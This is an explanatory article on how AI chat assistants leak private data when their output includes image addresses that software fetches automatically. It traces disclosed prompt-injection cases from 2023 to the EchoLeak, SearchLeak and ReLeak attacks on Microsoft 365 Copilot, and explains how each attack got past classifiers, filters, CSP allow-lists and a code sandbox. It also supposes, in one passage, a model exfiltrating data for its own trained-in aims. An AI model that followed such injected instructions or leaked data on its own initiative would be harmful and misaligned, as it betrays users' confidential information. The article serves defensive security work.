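# Data leaks through automatically rendered or fetched AI output

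## How displaying a model's answer can send data out

When a chatbot answers, a language model produces text, and a separate application (such as a web page, phone app or code editor) turns that text into the headings, tables, links and pictures the user sees. This step is called rendering. If the text refers to a picture on another computer, the application has to fetch the picture before it can show it, and it usually does so without asking the user. Fetching the picture involves sending its address to the other computer, so any private information in the address, such as a name from the user's email, is sent too.

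Exfiltration means moving private data to a party who should not have it. It can happen through an automatic fetch, which is a network request that software makes, without anyone clicking, because an address appeared in text. Pictures are the simplest case and among the oldest in AI products. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* recounts that the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported such a flaw to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. Messaging apps that preview links and agents that open web pages make the same kind of request.

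### What a web address carries

The technical name for a web address is a URL. The standard from the IETF (2005), the body that publishes the internet's technical specifications, divides an address into five parts. Take this placeholder, on a domain that exists only for use in examples:

`https://example.com/charts/sales.png?region=north#legend`

- The scheme, `https`, names the protocol for the request.
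- The authority, `example.com`, identifies the server.
- The path, `/charts/sales.png`, identifies something on that server.
- The query, `region=north`, supplies extra data, often as pairs of a key and a value.
- The fragment, `legend`, points to a place inside whatever comes back.

To load this address, a browser contacts `example.com` and sends it the path and the query. According to Mozilla's *What is a URL?*, browsers never send the fragment, which is the part after the `#`.

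A server's owner can accept any text in the path and query of an address and send back the same picture every time, because neither part has to mean anything. In the early web, a path corresponded to a file on the server's disk, but today, Mozilla explains, it is mostly an abstraction, and each server has its own rules for the query. The text can also be fairly long. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) cites a recommendation that web software support addresses of at least 8,000 bytes, or roughly a thousand words of English.

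The server that receives the text also tends to keep it. According to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), websites commonly record requested addresses in server logs and analytics. Web requests can also carry data in a separate body, but Reschke and colleagues note that addresses are more likely to be logged, and they give this as one reason to keep sensitive queries out of addresses. An attacker can therefore collect the data with an ordinary web server and its ordinary logs, without writing special software.

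### From Markdown to a network request

Most chat models format their answers in Markdown, a plain-text notation that a program converts into HTML, the language of web pages. For example, asterisks around a word mark it for emphasis. A link has its text in square brackets, followed by the address in parentheses. An image uses the same notation with an exclamation mark in front.

That one character changes how a browser handles the address. *CommonMark Spec* (MacFarlane, 2024), an attempt to define the notation unambiguously, shows the link becoming an HTML element that a reader can click and the image becoming one that displays a picture. A browser normally requests a link's address only when someone clicks it, but it requests a picture as part of drawing the page. Other HTML elements also load content from an address, including video, audio, scripts and embedded web pages, and some applications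 allow those in a model's answer too.

Whether a request goes out depends on the application. MacFarlane describes the specification as covering parsing (working out which characters form an image) but not rendering, so developers can load every image, load images only from approved places, or print the raw text and load nothing. Markdown implementations have also diverged considerably over the years in how they parse text, and people often don't notice the differences at first because no text counts as a syntax error. The same answer may therefore trigger a network request in one application but not in another, and someone who reads only the model's text cannot tell which will happen.

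### The general sequence

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email, and one message mentions a confidential project called Heron. A leak then takes four steps.

1. The application puts the emails into the model's context, which is all the text available to the model as it composes an answer: the user's question, the earlier conversation, any documents, sometimes notes from previous conversations.
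2. The model writes its summary and includes an image with the address `https://example.com/logo.png?project=heron`.
3. The application converts the answer to HTML, and the user's browser requests that address in order to show the image.
4. The server at `example.com` records the request in its log and sends back a logo, or nothing.

Whoever runs the server can now read the project's name. The user sees a summary with a small logo, or perhaps a broken-image icon, and may notice nothing. OpenAI points out that a forced request like this can leak data even when the visible conversation contains nothing sensitive.

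Each of the four steps is a normal function on its own. An email assistant has to read email, models have good reasons to include pictures in their answers, and putting data in an address is the normal way to ask a server for something specific, such as a map of a particular town. The harm comes from combining the steps, especially from the second, where private data ends up in an address that leads to a stranger's server.

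### Why a model would write such an address

A request for a summary doesn't call for a logo with a project name attached. In the publicly disclosed attacks, such additions result from prompt injection, in which a model reads instructions hidden in content and follows them as if its user had given them. One of the emails in the example might contain a passage that tells the assistant to add the image. Microsoft (2025) similarly describes the indirect form of the attack as specially crafted data that the model misinterprets as instructions, and lists theft of the user's data among the possible results.

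The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection". He based it on SQL injection, an older attack in which text that a visitor types into a web form reaches the database as a command. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) traces both attacks to mixing trusted and untrusted material. An application joins the user's question, its own instructions and the outside document into a single sequence of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. Models cannot reliably tell which instructions in that sequence they should follow and which are just part of the document. Willison also distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which users themselves get a model to produce something forbidden. The victim of a prompt injection is the user, who may only have asked for a summary.

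Models have become harder to fool with simple attacks. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that early attacks could be as simple as a direct command in a Wikipedia article, which models not trained against such attacks would often follow. Attackers have since moved towards social engineering, using plausible pretexts that also work on human staff. In a 2025 case that outside researchers reported to OpenAI, an email posed as routine follow-up to a staff restructuring and claimed that the assistant had authority to submit an employee's details to a compliance system. The attack worked in half of the tests that used one particular user request.

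OpenAI adds that most of the attempts it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. Willison, writing about commercial filters that advertise catching 95% of attacks, considers that rate a failing grade in web security. His objection is strong when an attacker can rephrase and try again with almost no effort, as anyone with an email account can. The two disagree less about what to do, since OpenAI also advises developers to assume that some manipulation will succeed and to limit the damage.

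### The lethal trifecta

Willison uses the name "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together let an outsider steal data through an AI system:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written;
- the ability to communicate with the outside in a way that could carry the data off.

An assistant that reads a user's email has two of the three from the start, since email is private and anyone can send it. The third, a way to send data out, is easy for a developer to miss because it may not appear in the assistant's list of tools. The list might contain only a mail search and a calendar lookup, with no tool for sending messages and no web browser, but data can still get out if the window that shows the assistant's answers loads images. Taking tools away from the model doesn't prevent this, because the display software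 makes the image request. Willison counts image loading as external communication for this reason, and even counts a link that the user might click.

Willison's list of affected products runs from ChatGPT in April 2023 through Google Bard, Slack, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude app for iOS to ChatGPT Operator in February 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of these cases promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out rather than by stopping the model from following stray instructions. In a later post, Willison says that of the three capabilities involved (seeing private data, reading outside documents and sending data out), the last is generally the easiest to remove. This makes sense because an assistant loses very little if it cannot show images from unknown servers, but loses most of its use if it cannot see private data or read outside documents. However, vendors can make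 this fix only in products they control, and a user who connects tools from several vendors may recombine all three capabilities.

### Side channels, covert channels and the model's part in a leak

An outbound channel is any path, intended or not, by which information can leave a system. Two kinds matter here, and image loading can serve as either.

An assistant might answer a question about a clinic by showing a map. The web address of the map image contains the clinic's location, so the map company receives it. This can reveal something about the user's health, but only as a by-product of drawing the map. A path that reveals information unintentionally is called a side channel. A covert channel is a path not meant for communication that someone deliberately uses to communicate. The Heron logo was used as a covert channel, because image loading exists to display pictures and whoever wrote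 the hidden instructions used it to send out a project name. The two requests might look much alike in a server log, which doesn't record whether anyone meant to send the information.

A message can also be "covert" without being disguised. Anyone who looks at the address can read the word "heron" in it. How much a better-hidden message could carry is a separate question, with its own theory that grew out of operating-system security in the 1970s.

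The someone with a purpose is normally an outsider who has manipulated the model, but it could in principle be the model. A model might put private data into an address with no injected instruction anywhere in its context, because doing so served some aim it had picked up in training. Such a model leaks on its own account. It needs only two parts of the trifecta, the private data and the way out, and so a system that admits no untrusted content at all would be safe from the outsider and still exposed to the model. (A third possibility is plain error, as when a model copies a customer number into a link because the link seemed to need one.)

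Some defences are aimed at leaks caused by hostile instructions. Scanning incoming documents for such instructions can't catch a leak that happens without them, and training a model to refuse them does little about a leak the model itself initiates. Restricting requests works the same way in both cases, because a browser that blocks images from unknown servers does so regardless of why the model wrote the address.

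### Three questions to ask of any automatic fetch

The machine that makes the request determines whose network rules apply and whose logs hold a record. In the Heron example, it is the user's own computer. For a link preview, it may be a server that belongs to the messaging company, and for an agent, a rented machine in a data centre. For example, a strict firewall around the machine that runs the model has no effect on a picture that an employee's phone loads at home.

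Displaying the answer may be enough to trigger the request that sends data out. In other cases, the request may happen only when the user clicks a link, a message arrives in a chat, or an agent chooses a page to open. PromptArmor, a security firm, points out that link previews in apps such as Telegram and Slack make the same type of network request as a click, so data can leak even if the user never clicks the link.

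Someone reading the finished answer sees a picture but usually not its address. A monitor that reads the model's raw text has the address but may not detect whether any software fetched it. A network administrator may have a record of the traffic without knowing which conversation produced it. The application is better placed to stop a leak because it handles the address before the request goes out. At that point, OpenAI checks whether the address already exists on the public web, and if it doesn't, ChatGPT either looks for another source or shows the user a warning. In an ordinary chat window, the browser requests a picture as soon as the answer appears, so the user has no time to object and the application's developers must decide beforehand whether to block the request.

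## Images that load inside the chat window

The software engineer Roman Samoilenko demonstrated a data leak through images in the March 2023 version of ChatGPT in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*. His example begins with the common habit of copying text from a website and pasting it into a chat.

1. The user copies a paragraph from a website whose owner has set up the page to slip extra text in with it.
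2. The user pastes everything into ChatGPT and asks a question. The extra text tells the model to add an image to its answer and to put part of the conversation in the image's address.
3. The model answers the question and adds the image, and the browser's request carries the piece of conversation to the website owner's server.

Samoilenko's server returned a single transparent pixel, so the answer looked almost exactly as it would have without the image. Checkmarx's *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents* describes a 2025 demonstration against Microsoft's Copilot Chat in which the image never appeared in the chat but the request for it still went out. The software may therefore have requested an image even when the user sees none.

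Samoilenko also used the extra text to make ChatGPT add the image to all its later answers in the same chat, so his server collected each new question. But the attack was unreliable because the model's answers varied from one attempt to the next. The user might also notice the addition as it appeared if ChatGPT was running slowly. Samoilenko found it easy to extract the user's earlier questions or code but very difficult to extract passwords or access keys. That difficulty seems to have been temporary, since several later demonstrations described below did obtain such secrets.

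An image request reveals information about the user even when its address contains no private text. The Hacker News (2026) reported in May that ChatGPT was loading images from web pages it had just summarised. The requests revealed the user's IP address (which identifies an internet connection), browser details, and the address of the page that made the request. Any website receives much the same information from an ordinary visitor, but someone who asks an assistant to read a page may not expect their own computer to contact the site. The security firm Permiso, which found the flaw, was also concerned that outsiders could place links and fake security alerts inside an interface that users trust.

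### The first reports, in 2023

Samoilenko found the problem at the end of March 2023, and Johann Rehberger found it independently a few days later. In *ChatGPT Plugins*, Rehberger explained that it would soon matter more because plugins, add-ons that let ChatGPT fetch web pages and video transcripts, could bring in hostile text without anyone copying and pasting it. He reported the flaw to OpenAI on 9 April. After some correspondence, OpenAI told him that this was a feature and that it planned no changes.

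Samoilenko had accepted that users are responsible for checking what they paste, though he also thought OpenAI shouldn't let ChatGPT reply with images. Plugins weakened the case for relying on users to check, because they rarely read the full text of a page that software fetches for them.

Rehberger had written to Microsoft one day earlier about Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser. In Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, he showed that an attacker could use a comment or an advertisement on a page to steal other data from that page. In his video, the image does not appear until a couple of exchanges after the model has read the hostile text, so a user would find it hard to connect the two.

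In Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*, Rehberger described the same flaw in Anthropic's Claude, where the instructions could come from a file the user had uploaded. He then found it on two sites where developers try out models, which he covered in Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground* and *Google Cloud Vertex AI*. He rated both cases as medium severity because neither site could yet pull in outside content, so an attacker mostly had to hope that someone would paste it in. Google similarly assessed the impact as high and the likelihood as low.

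| Product | Report (2023) | Fix | Interval | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 8 April | 15 June | 68 days | Images load only from a few Microsoft domains |
| ChatGPT | 9 April | December (partial) | About 8 months | The web app checks an image's address before loading it |
| Claude | 12 July | 26 July | 14 days | The user must click "Show Image" |
| Azure AI Playground | 24 July | 13 September | 51 days | An added space stops the notation from working as an image |
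| Vertex AI's Generative AI Studio | 30 August | 19 October | 50 days at most | The site displays neither images nor links |

These intervals are only approximate. Google accepted the Vertex AI report within 22 minutes, and Rehberger thinks the fix was in place some weeks before he asked about it. For Bing Chat, the table gives the date Microsoft notified him, but in a 2026 post on Embrace The Red he dated the fix to May. He inferred most of the changes by testing the products from outside, so the vendors may have done more than he could see.

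Even so, the gap between OpenAI and the others is large, and technical difficulty doesn't explain it. Microsoft's change to the Azure site was one extra space. OpenAI had decided there was nothing to fix. It reversed that position only in December, when it added a check that at first covered only the web app, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*.

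### Later products with the same flaw

Several public accounts of this flaw and its fixes were available by the end of 2023, but the flaw kept appearing, often in programming tools, where the private data includes source code and access keys.

GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant that answers questions about code, was an early example. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot Chat* describes how Rehberger placed instructions in a source file and asked the assistant to explain the code. The answer included an image whose address carried information from the chat. He reported this on 25 February 2024, and GitHub replied in early March that it was already tracking the problem. It confirmed a fix on 12 June, after he asked for an update. It seemed to Rehberger that Copilot Chat had stopped showing Markdown images altogether, but Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat* described the fix as blocking images from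 untrusted domains. Willison also listed Writer.com, Amazon Q and Google NotebookLM among earlier products with the same flaw.

More cases followed. Willison's *Google AI Studio data exfiltration demo* describes one in Google AI Studio, after Google had already fixed this kind of leak in Vertex AI. A single hostile document uploaded with a set of employee reviews could expose the contents of the others. *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* (Willison, 2025) describes another case, in the chatbot of the code-hosting service GitLab. Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Amp Code* reports that a demonstration Rehberger had written long before also worked on the programming assistant Amp. By July 2026, Willison had tagged 45 posts about data theft through AI products, though not all of them involve images.

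Vendors have responded very differently. The developers of Continue, an open-source assistant for the code editor Visual Studio Code, were the quickest. VerSprite's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Continue* describes two versions of the attack. In one, the instructions were in a local file, and the attack was zero-click, meaning it needed no click or approval from the victim. In the other, they were on a web page, and Continue asked the user's permission before opening it. Once the user agreed, the assistant could read a local file of passwords and keys and send its contents out through an image, even though the user had only approved opening the page. VerSprite reported the flaw on 20 August 2025, and the developers acknowledged it and released a fix the next day. Continue now asks before it loads an external image, and it restricts access to certain files.

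Hugging Face, which runs a popular site for sharing AI models, has received at least two public warnings about its chat app, HuggingChat. In *Exploiting HuggingFace's Assistants to Extract Users' Data*, Dror and Lanyado (2024) built a custom assistant that collected its users' email addresses, partly through image loading. Hugging Face placed the responsibility on users, according to Techzine's *Hugging Chat Assistants can be used for data exfiltration*. That position was somewhat reasonable while the attack required people to choose a stranger's assistant.

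It fits the second case less well. PromptArmor's *HuggingFace Chat Exfiltrates Data* demonstrates an attack on a user who uploads confidential quarterly figures, adds a web page of customer reviews and asks how to win back an unhappy customer. Instructions hidden on the review page cause the model to add a one-pixel image whose address contains the figures. PromptArmor reported this on 1 December 2025 and published its findings after Hugging Face's security team did not respond.

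In November 2025, Google released Antigravity, a code editor with a built-in agent, which it had developed from code licensed from Windsurf, a competing editor. Rehberger had reported an image flaw to Windsurf that May. In Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, he described quickly getting one of his old Windsurf examples to work in Antigravity. The agent read a developer's file of secrets and sent them out in an image address.

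Google gave researchers somewhat inconsistent answers. Willison's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* (2025) reports that Google told one researcher that image leaks were intended behaviour. Deadbits' *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025) says a researcher who reported a related flaw got the same answer within a day, with a link to a known issue about images. But Google's bug-reporting page, as quoted on Brian Lovin's site, acknowledges that the agent can leak files through addresses in its Markdown, and Willison noted that Google was working on fixes. Antigravity was still loading remote images when Odson and Morris tested it for their June 2026 post, *Faking the Pipeline*.

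Microsoft also turned down a report about Copilot Chat, the product line where GitHub had fixed this flaw a year earlier. Checkmarx showed in October 2025 that an image could carry an access key out of a developer's environment. Microsoft replied in November that this was not a security vulnerability. It said that the attack needed several non-default actions by the user, didn't work reliably and came with warnings, and that it expects developers to review and trust the code they run. The need for user actions and the unreliability are fair grounds for a lower severity rating. The point about reviewing code is weaker, because developers often ask an assistant about unfamiliar code to find out whether they can trust it.

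### Blocking images or asking first

The simplest remedy is to load no external images. Google did this for Vertex AI and also removed links, which Rehberger thought was probably the best possible security fix, especially for a site that needs neither. In a general assistant, however, users would lose product photos, maps and charts stored on other sites. Developers can reduce this loss by providing images through a dedicated feature separate from Markdown, as Rehberger suggested in 2023. An application could then display a chart it had drawn itself without fetching images from any address the model wrote.

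Microsoft let Bing Chat load images only from domains on an allow-list, a list of approved destinations. The site sent the browser this list in a Content Security Policy (CSP), which sets rules about where a page may load content from. Images that Bing created still appeared, but images from elsewhere didn't. A CSP is a useful addition to a filter that removes image notation from the model's text, because the browser enforces the CSP when the page requests an image, even if the filter has missed some unusual notation. Outsiders can also read a CSP, whereas Rehberger could only guess at how OpenAI's check made its decisions. PromptArmor and Checkmarx both recommend a CSP alongside controls on the Markdown itself.

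The drawback for users is that pictures from unlisted sites don't load, even harmless ones. For developers, the drawback is that every domain on the list has to be safe, including any that forward requests or store what they receive. MintMCP, a software vendor, reports that GitHub disabled images in Copilot Chat on 14 August 2025 after researchers had got data out through GitHub's own image service. (This may concern a different version from the one Rehberger tested, since Copilot Chat runs both in code editors and on GitHub's website.)

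Asking before loading an image, as Claude and Continue did, preserves the most function because the user can still view a picture from any site by clicking. Rehberger considered Anthropic's version imperfect but agreed that it stopped the automatic leak. The protection depends on what the user sees before clicking. A button labeled only "Show Image" doesn't show where the request will go, so PromptArmor recommends displaying the full address. Odson and Morris add that an approval request protects the user only if it shows the real action and destination rather than the model's description of them.

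Even a full address can be hard to judge, because many legitimate image addresses contain long, meaningless strings of letters and numbers. People who have just asked for a chart will also be inclined to click. Blocking is the safer default for an assistant that handles private data, because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Asking the user makes more sense where people regularly need pictures from sites that the developer can't list in advance.

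These image controls don't cover links that a user clicks. Google's Gemini app doesn't load external images, but when Checkmarx reported the problem with links in October 2025, Google closed the report four days later as infeasible to fix. Gemini does remove links that Google knows to be malicious, but this can't cover a domain that an attacker has just registered. Still, requiring a click gives the user some chance to notice the attack.

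### Why new products repeat a known flaw

The flaw recurs partly because it comes with a feature that developers want. Formatted answers are easier to read, and developers usually produce them by adding existing software that displays Markdown, including images. In *Data exfiltration via Markdown image tags*, Chi (2026), writing for a vendor, argues that developers of new chat products turn on Markdown for its looks and then rediscover the bug.

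This kind of leak can be hard to spot in testing because the application works as intended until it encounters a hostile document. *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering in RAG Chatbot Frontend* (veganmosfet, 2025) demonstrates the problem with a chatbot that searches a collection of documents before it answers. One PDF contained hidden instructions. When a user typed a phrase that matched the hidden text, the chatbot retrieved it, and the answer sent the user's name to an outside server. The user had not opened the PDF or asked for it.

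Companies also tend to fix the flaw in one product without fixing it in others. Google removed images from one product in 2023, but AI Studio later had the same flaw. Google blocks external images in Gemini, but it later shipped Antigravity with a flaw that Rehberger had reported to the code's previous owner six months earlier. OpenAI had to add its first check to each app separately, and the iPhone version initially lacked it. In 2026, Rehberger called the flaw one of the most common in AI applications and warned that a company's own developers may not know that a good defence exists, or may not use it.

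How a vendor classifies the problem seems to matter more than whether it knows about it or how hard it is to fix. Some vendors read a report and declined to act. The fixes aren't always difficult, since Continue's developers needed about a day and Rehberger described the Antigravity problems as relatively simple to fix. In its reply to Checkmarx about links, Google explained that filing something as a security vulnerability imposes monitoring and escalation on the product team. A report closed as intended behaviour, or as the user's responsibility, brings no such pressure, and the image keeps loading until someone on the product team decides to change it.

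## Approved domains and the services that pass requests on

Large companies often run search engines, preview services and image proxies on the same domains as their pictures, so a developer who approves a domain for its pictures may approve these services too. Some of these trusted services act as relays, fetching any address on behalf of whoever sends it. Since June 2025, researchers have repeatedly used relays to get private data out of AI assistants, even though the users' browsers would have refused to contact an attacker's server directly.

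### How a browser applies the list

A CSP is a line of text with separate rules for pictures, scripts, embedded pages and other kinds of content. A site that wants pictures only from its own server and one other might send this:

`Content-Security-Policy: img-src 'self' https://pictures.example.com`

Before the browser requests a picture, it compares the picture's address with the entries after `img-src`. It checks the scheme and the domain, and the path if the entry includes one. If no entry matches, the browser doesn't send the request. The logo in the Heron example was on `example.com`, which this list doesn't include, so the project's name would have stayed private. A developer can also write `*.example.com` to approve every subdomain. This is convenient when pictures are spread over many servers, but it also approves any other service the company runs on those subdomains.

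When a browser checks an address against the domains approved by a Content Security Policy (CSP), it ignores the query. Suppose `pictures.example.com` is approved and runs a tool that makes thumbnails of pictures from other sites, taking each picture's address from the query. The browser sends the request because the domain is approved. The tool then contacts the outside server, passing on any private data in the picture's address. This second request comes from another machine, so the browser can't detect it and the CSP, which governs only the browser, can't block it.

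A server can also answer a request by redirecting the browser to another address, which the browser then requests itself. Under the W3C's CSP standard, the browser checks the new address against the list of approved domains too, although it ignores any paths in the list's entries after a redirect. The browser therefore blocks a redirect from an approved domain to an unlisted one. An application that checks addresses with its own code doesn't get this protection automatically. If it checks only the address the model wrote, a redirect can send the request to any domain.

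### EchoLeak

To answer an employee's question, Microsoft 365 Copilot searches their mailbox, files, internal sites and Teams chats, and adds what it finds to the model's context. Only employees can use it, but outsiders can add to what it searches by emailing an employee.

Aim Labs, the research group of the security firm Aim Security, used this opening in an attack it named EchoLeak. The flaw is catalogued as CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the finders' account. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for the model, and the employee later asks Copilot an ordinary question. If Copilot's search returns the email, the instructions cause the model to put sensitive information from its context into the address of an image. Displaying the answer then sends the data out, even if the employee never opens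 the email or clicks anything.

Microsoft had several protections that should have interrupted this sequence. The table draws on Ravia's post and a later case study, *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025).

| Protection | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Keep hostile instructions from reaching the model | It missed the email, which read like a request to a human colleague |
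| Link and image filter | Remove outside addresses from the answer | It didn't recognise reference-style Markdown, a less common notation |
| Content Security Policy | Stop the browser loading images from unapproved domains | It blocked the attacker's domain but allowed a Teams service that forwarded the request |
| Source references | Show the user which documents Copilot used | Copilot left out the email, because the email told it to |

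The email was hard for the classifier to catch because, as Ravia points out, it never mentioned AI or Copilot, and developers have few good collections of real attacks to train such classifiers on. The filter failed because Markdown has more than one way to write a link or an image, and the filter covered only some of them. A filter that ran on the finished HTML would have avoided this problem, since every notation produces the same kind of HTML element.

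Once the researchers had bypassed the first two protections, the answer contained an image on their server, but the CSP stopped the browser from loading it. They then had to look for an approved domain that would pass the request on. There were many to search, because the image policy that Ravia published has 29 different entries, 11 of which approve all subdomains of a domain.

The researchers first found a service in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, that would fetch an outside address, but it worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A preview service in Microsoft Teams had no such requirement. Copilot's page could load images from Teams, and the Teams service would fetch content from an address supplied in the request. The browser therefore contacted Teams, which then contacted the attacker. An administrator who looked at the employee's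 network traffic would have seen a connection to Teams, which is normal in a company that uses it.

Aim Labs reported its findings to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral, some remedial work followed in April, and Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May. Microsoft and Aim Labs made the flaw public on 11 June. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* gives its severity as 9.3 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Customers did not need to install anything, and Ravia believes no setting available to them could have prevented the attack.

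Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a real victim. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Microsoft had found no evidence of exploitation, and Ravia adds that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Neither account describes how Microsoft checked, but it was better placed to check than its customers because the stolen data would have passed through Microsoft's relay.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production system. Willison described it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Both descriptions are reasonable. Samoilenko had demonstrated the same basic leak in 2023, but earlier demonstrations generally needed the user to paste something in or direct the assistant to a hostile page. EchoLeak needed only an email address and an employee who used Copilot as intended. An attacker still couldn't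 be sure that Copilot's search would return the email. Ravia reports that it did for questions on various topics, but gives no success rate.

### Where to put the defence

Ravia argues that the most suspicious feature of the email was that it came from outside the company yet caused the model to draw on information from inside. Aim Labs calls this an "LLM scope violation" and thinks defenders need the narrower term because "prompt injection" covers too much. Ravia compares it to the stack overflow, one type of the memory error known as a buffer overflow. Once programmers had singled out that type, they could protect against it specifically, using a marker value in memory that reveals when data has spilled over.

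The comparison is only partly useful, because a program can check whether a marker value has changed, but somebody has to judge whether the sender of an email is asking for information they shouldn't have. Legitimate outside senders often ask for internal information, such as a client asking about the state of an order. Copilot could keep outside emails apart from internal files, but that would make it worse at helping the employee answer the client.

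Reddy and Gujral suggest this kind of separation among many other measures, and assess which parts of the attack each should stop. They expect separating trusted and untrusted text to reduce the chance that the model follows instructions in the email, but not to stop the automatic leak by itself. They expect a strict CSP, a list of approved addresses, or a proxy that accepts only signed addresses to block the leak. They based these ratings on reasoning about the published attack, without running experiments or having access to Microsoft's filters.

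A careful developer could easily make the same mistake while following Reddy and Gujral's advice on CSPs. They recommend approving only first-party domains, meaning the company's own, and avoiding wildcards. But Teams is a first-party domain for Microsoft, so the ownership rule alone would not have excluded it. A shorter list without wildcards would have given the researchers fewer services to try, and might have excluded Teams. Developers also need to know what each approved service does with the requests it receives. Reddy and Gujral also recommend combining the CSP with controls on the servers' outgoing traffic, which is closer to where EchoLeak's last step took place.

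### SearchLeak

A year later, researchers got data out of the same product through a different Microsoft relay. *SearchLeak*, which the data security firm Varonis published on 15 June 2026, describes an attack on the search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. Microsoft tracked the flaw as CVE-2026-42824 and had fixed it by the time of publication.

SearchLeak began with a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Such links can contain a search phrase, so that a colleague who opens one sees the results immediately. Copilot also treated the phrase as instructions, so an attacker could write a link that made Copilot search the victim's mailbox and put what it found into an image's address. Because the link led to Microsoft's own site, tools that look for links to suspicious domains were unlikely to block it.

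Microsoft's protection against images in Copilot's answers converted any HTML into plain text, but only after the answer was finished. Copilot displays an answer piece by piece as the model produces it, so the browser had already requested the image before the conversion. Someone who inspected the final answer would find harmless text and no sign that it had briefly been a working image. Varonis recommends cleaning the output at the moment of display.

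The CSP again prevented the browser from contacting the attacker's server, but it approved Bing's domain, and this time Bing passed the request on. Bing can search for pictures similar to one on the web, which requires its servers to fetch that picture. Bing was on the list Ravia had published a year earlier, so anyone reviewing that list after EchoLeak could have asked whether Bing fetched outside addresses too.

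Varonis classifies Bing's part as server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an outsider gets a server to make a request they have chosen. This type of flaw is more than a decade old. Companies usually worry that an outsider will use it to reach machines inside their network, so they block the server from contacting internal addresses. That doesn't help against SearchLeak or EchoLeak, because the relay contacts an ordinary server on the public internet, as it was built to do.

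Varonis demonstrated the attack with email titles, which can contain one-time security codes. It says the attack could have reached anything the victim could find through Copilot, including calendar entries and files. The victim had to click the link, which led to a disagreement about the flaw's severity. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* reports that Microsoft gave the flaw a CVSS score of 6.5 (medium) because an attack required user action. The US government's National Vulnerability Database judged that no user action was needed and gave it 7.5 (high).

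That judgement alone can explain the difference. If a flaw can be exploited over the internet without special access, and exposes data without altering it or disabling anything, the CVSS formula gives 7.5 when the user does nothing and 6.5 when the user has to act. Microsoft's answer fits Varonis's account better, since the attack began with a click. Yet The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) notes that Microsoft also labelled the flaw critical. A company that sorts its repairs by CVSS score alone could have put SearchLeak well below EchoLeak, even though both exposed much the same data and SearchLeak needed only one click on a genuine Microsoft link.

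### ReLeak

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the team behind EchoLeak became Cato AI Labs. Simonovich (2026) announced three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot in *ReLeak* on 3 December 2026. Faisal (2026) explains in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that each attack starts with an email that Copilot retrieves while answering an ordinary question. The three attacks differ in how the data leaves.

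| Way out | Where the outside request comes from | Identifier | Fixed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image in the answer | Bing's servers | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November |
| Office or PDF file that Copilot creates | Microsoft's background file processing | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November |
| Code that Copilot runs | Copilot's code interpreter | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September |

Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, a Russian-language report on Cato's findings, points out that the image attack and SearchLeak both used Bing's search infrastructure to pass data on, but that SearchLeak needed at least one click. Cato reported its three findings between 29 July and 20 August, at least six weeks after Varonis had described SearchLeak as fixed. Microsoft's changes in June evidently left some route through Bing open. Microsoft may, for instance, have stopped Copilot from producing SearchLeak's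 image without changing which outside addresses Bing would fetch.

In the file attack, Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF document containing an address with private data in it. Microsoft's servers then requested the address during the background processing they do on files stored in OneDrive and SharePoint. According to Antipov, this happened between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, whether or not the employee opened the document. A CSP on Copilot's page couldn't have prevented the request, because no browser took part, and a monitor that watched only the conversation would have missed it.

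The code attack sent data directly to an outside server instead of through a relay. Copilot can write and run small programs in a code interpreter, an isolated environment that Microsoft's documentation describes as having no network traffic in or out. Cato's researchers broke that isolation. Microsoft fixed this flaw first, within 28 to 50 days of the report, whereas fixes for the image and file attacks took roughly 12 to 16 weeks. This may be because code in the interpreter never needs internet access, so Microsoft could block all access without affecting users. Bing and the file service do need to fetch content, so Microsoft would have had to separate harmful requests from normal ones.

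Antipov reports that the code flaw's CVSS score rose from 7.4 to 8.6 on review. The other two flaws had no public scores when the attacks became known. Cato knew of no affected customers and hadn't established whether the flaws also affected agents that companies build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio, which can use the same code interpreter.

Cato's researchers used AI agents to design tests, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempts under human direction. Such agents reduce the work of searching a long list of approved services for one that forwards requests. Attackers can use them too, but so can the company that owns the list, and the company also has the source code.

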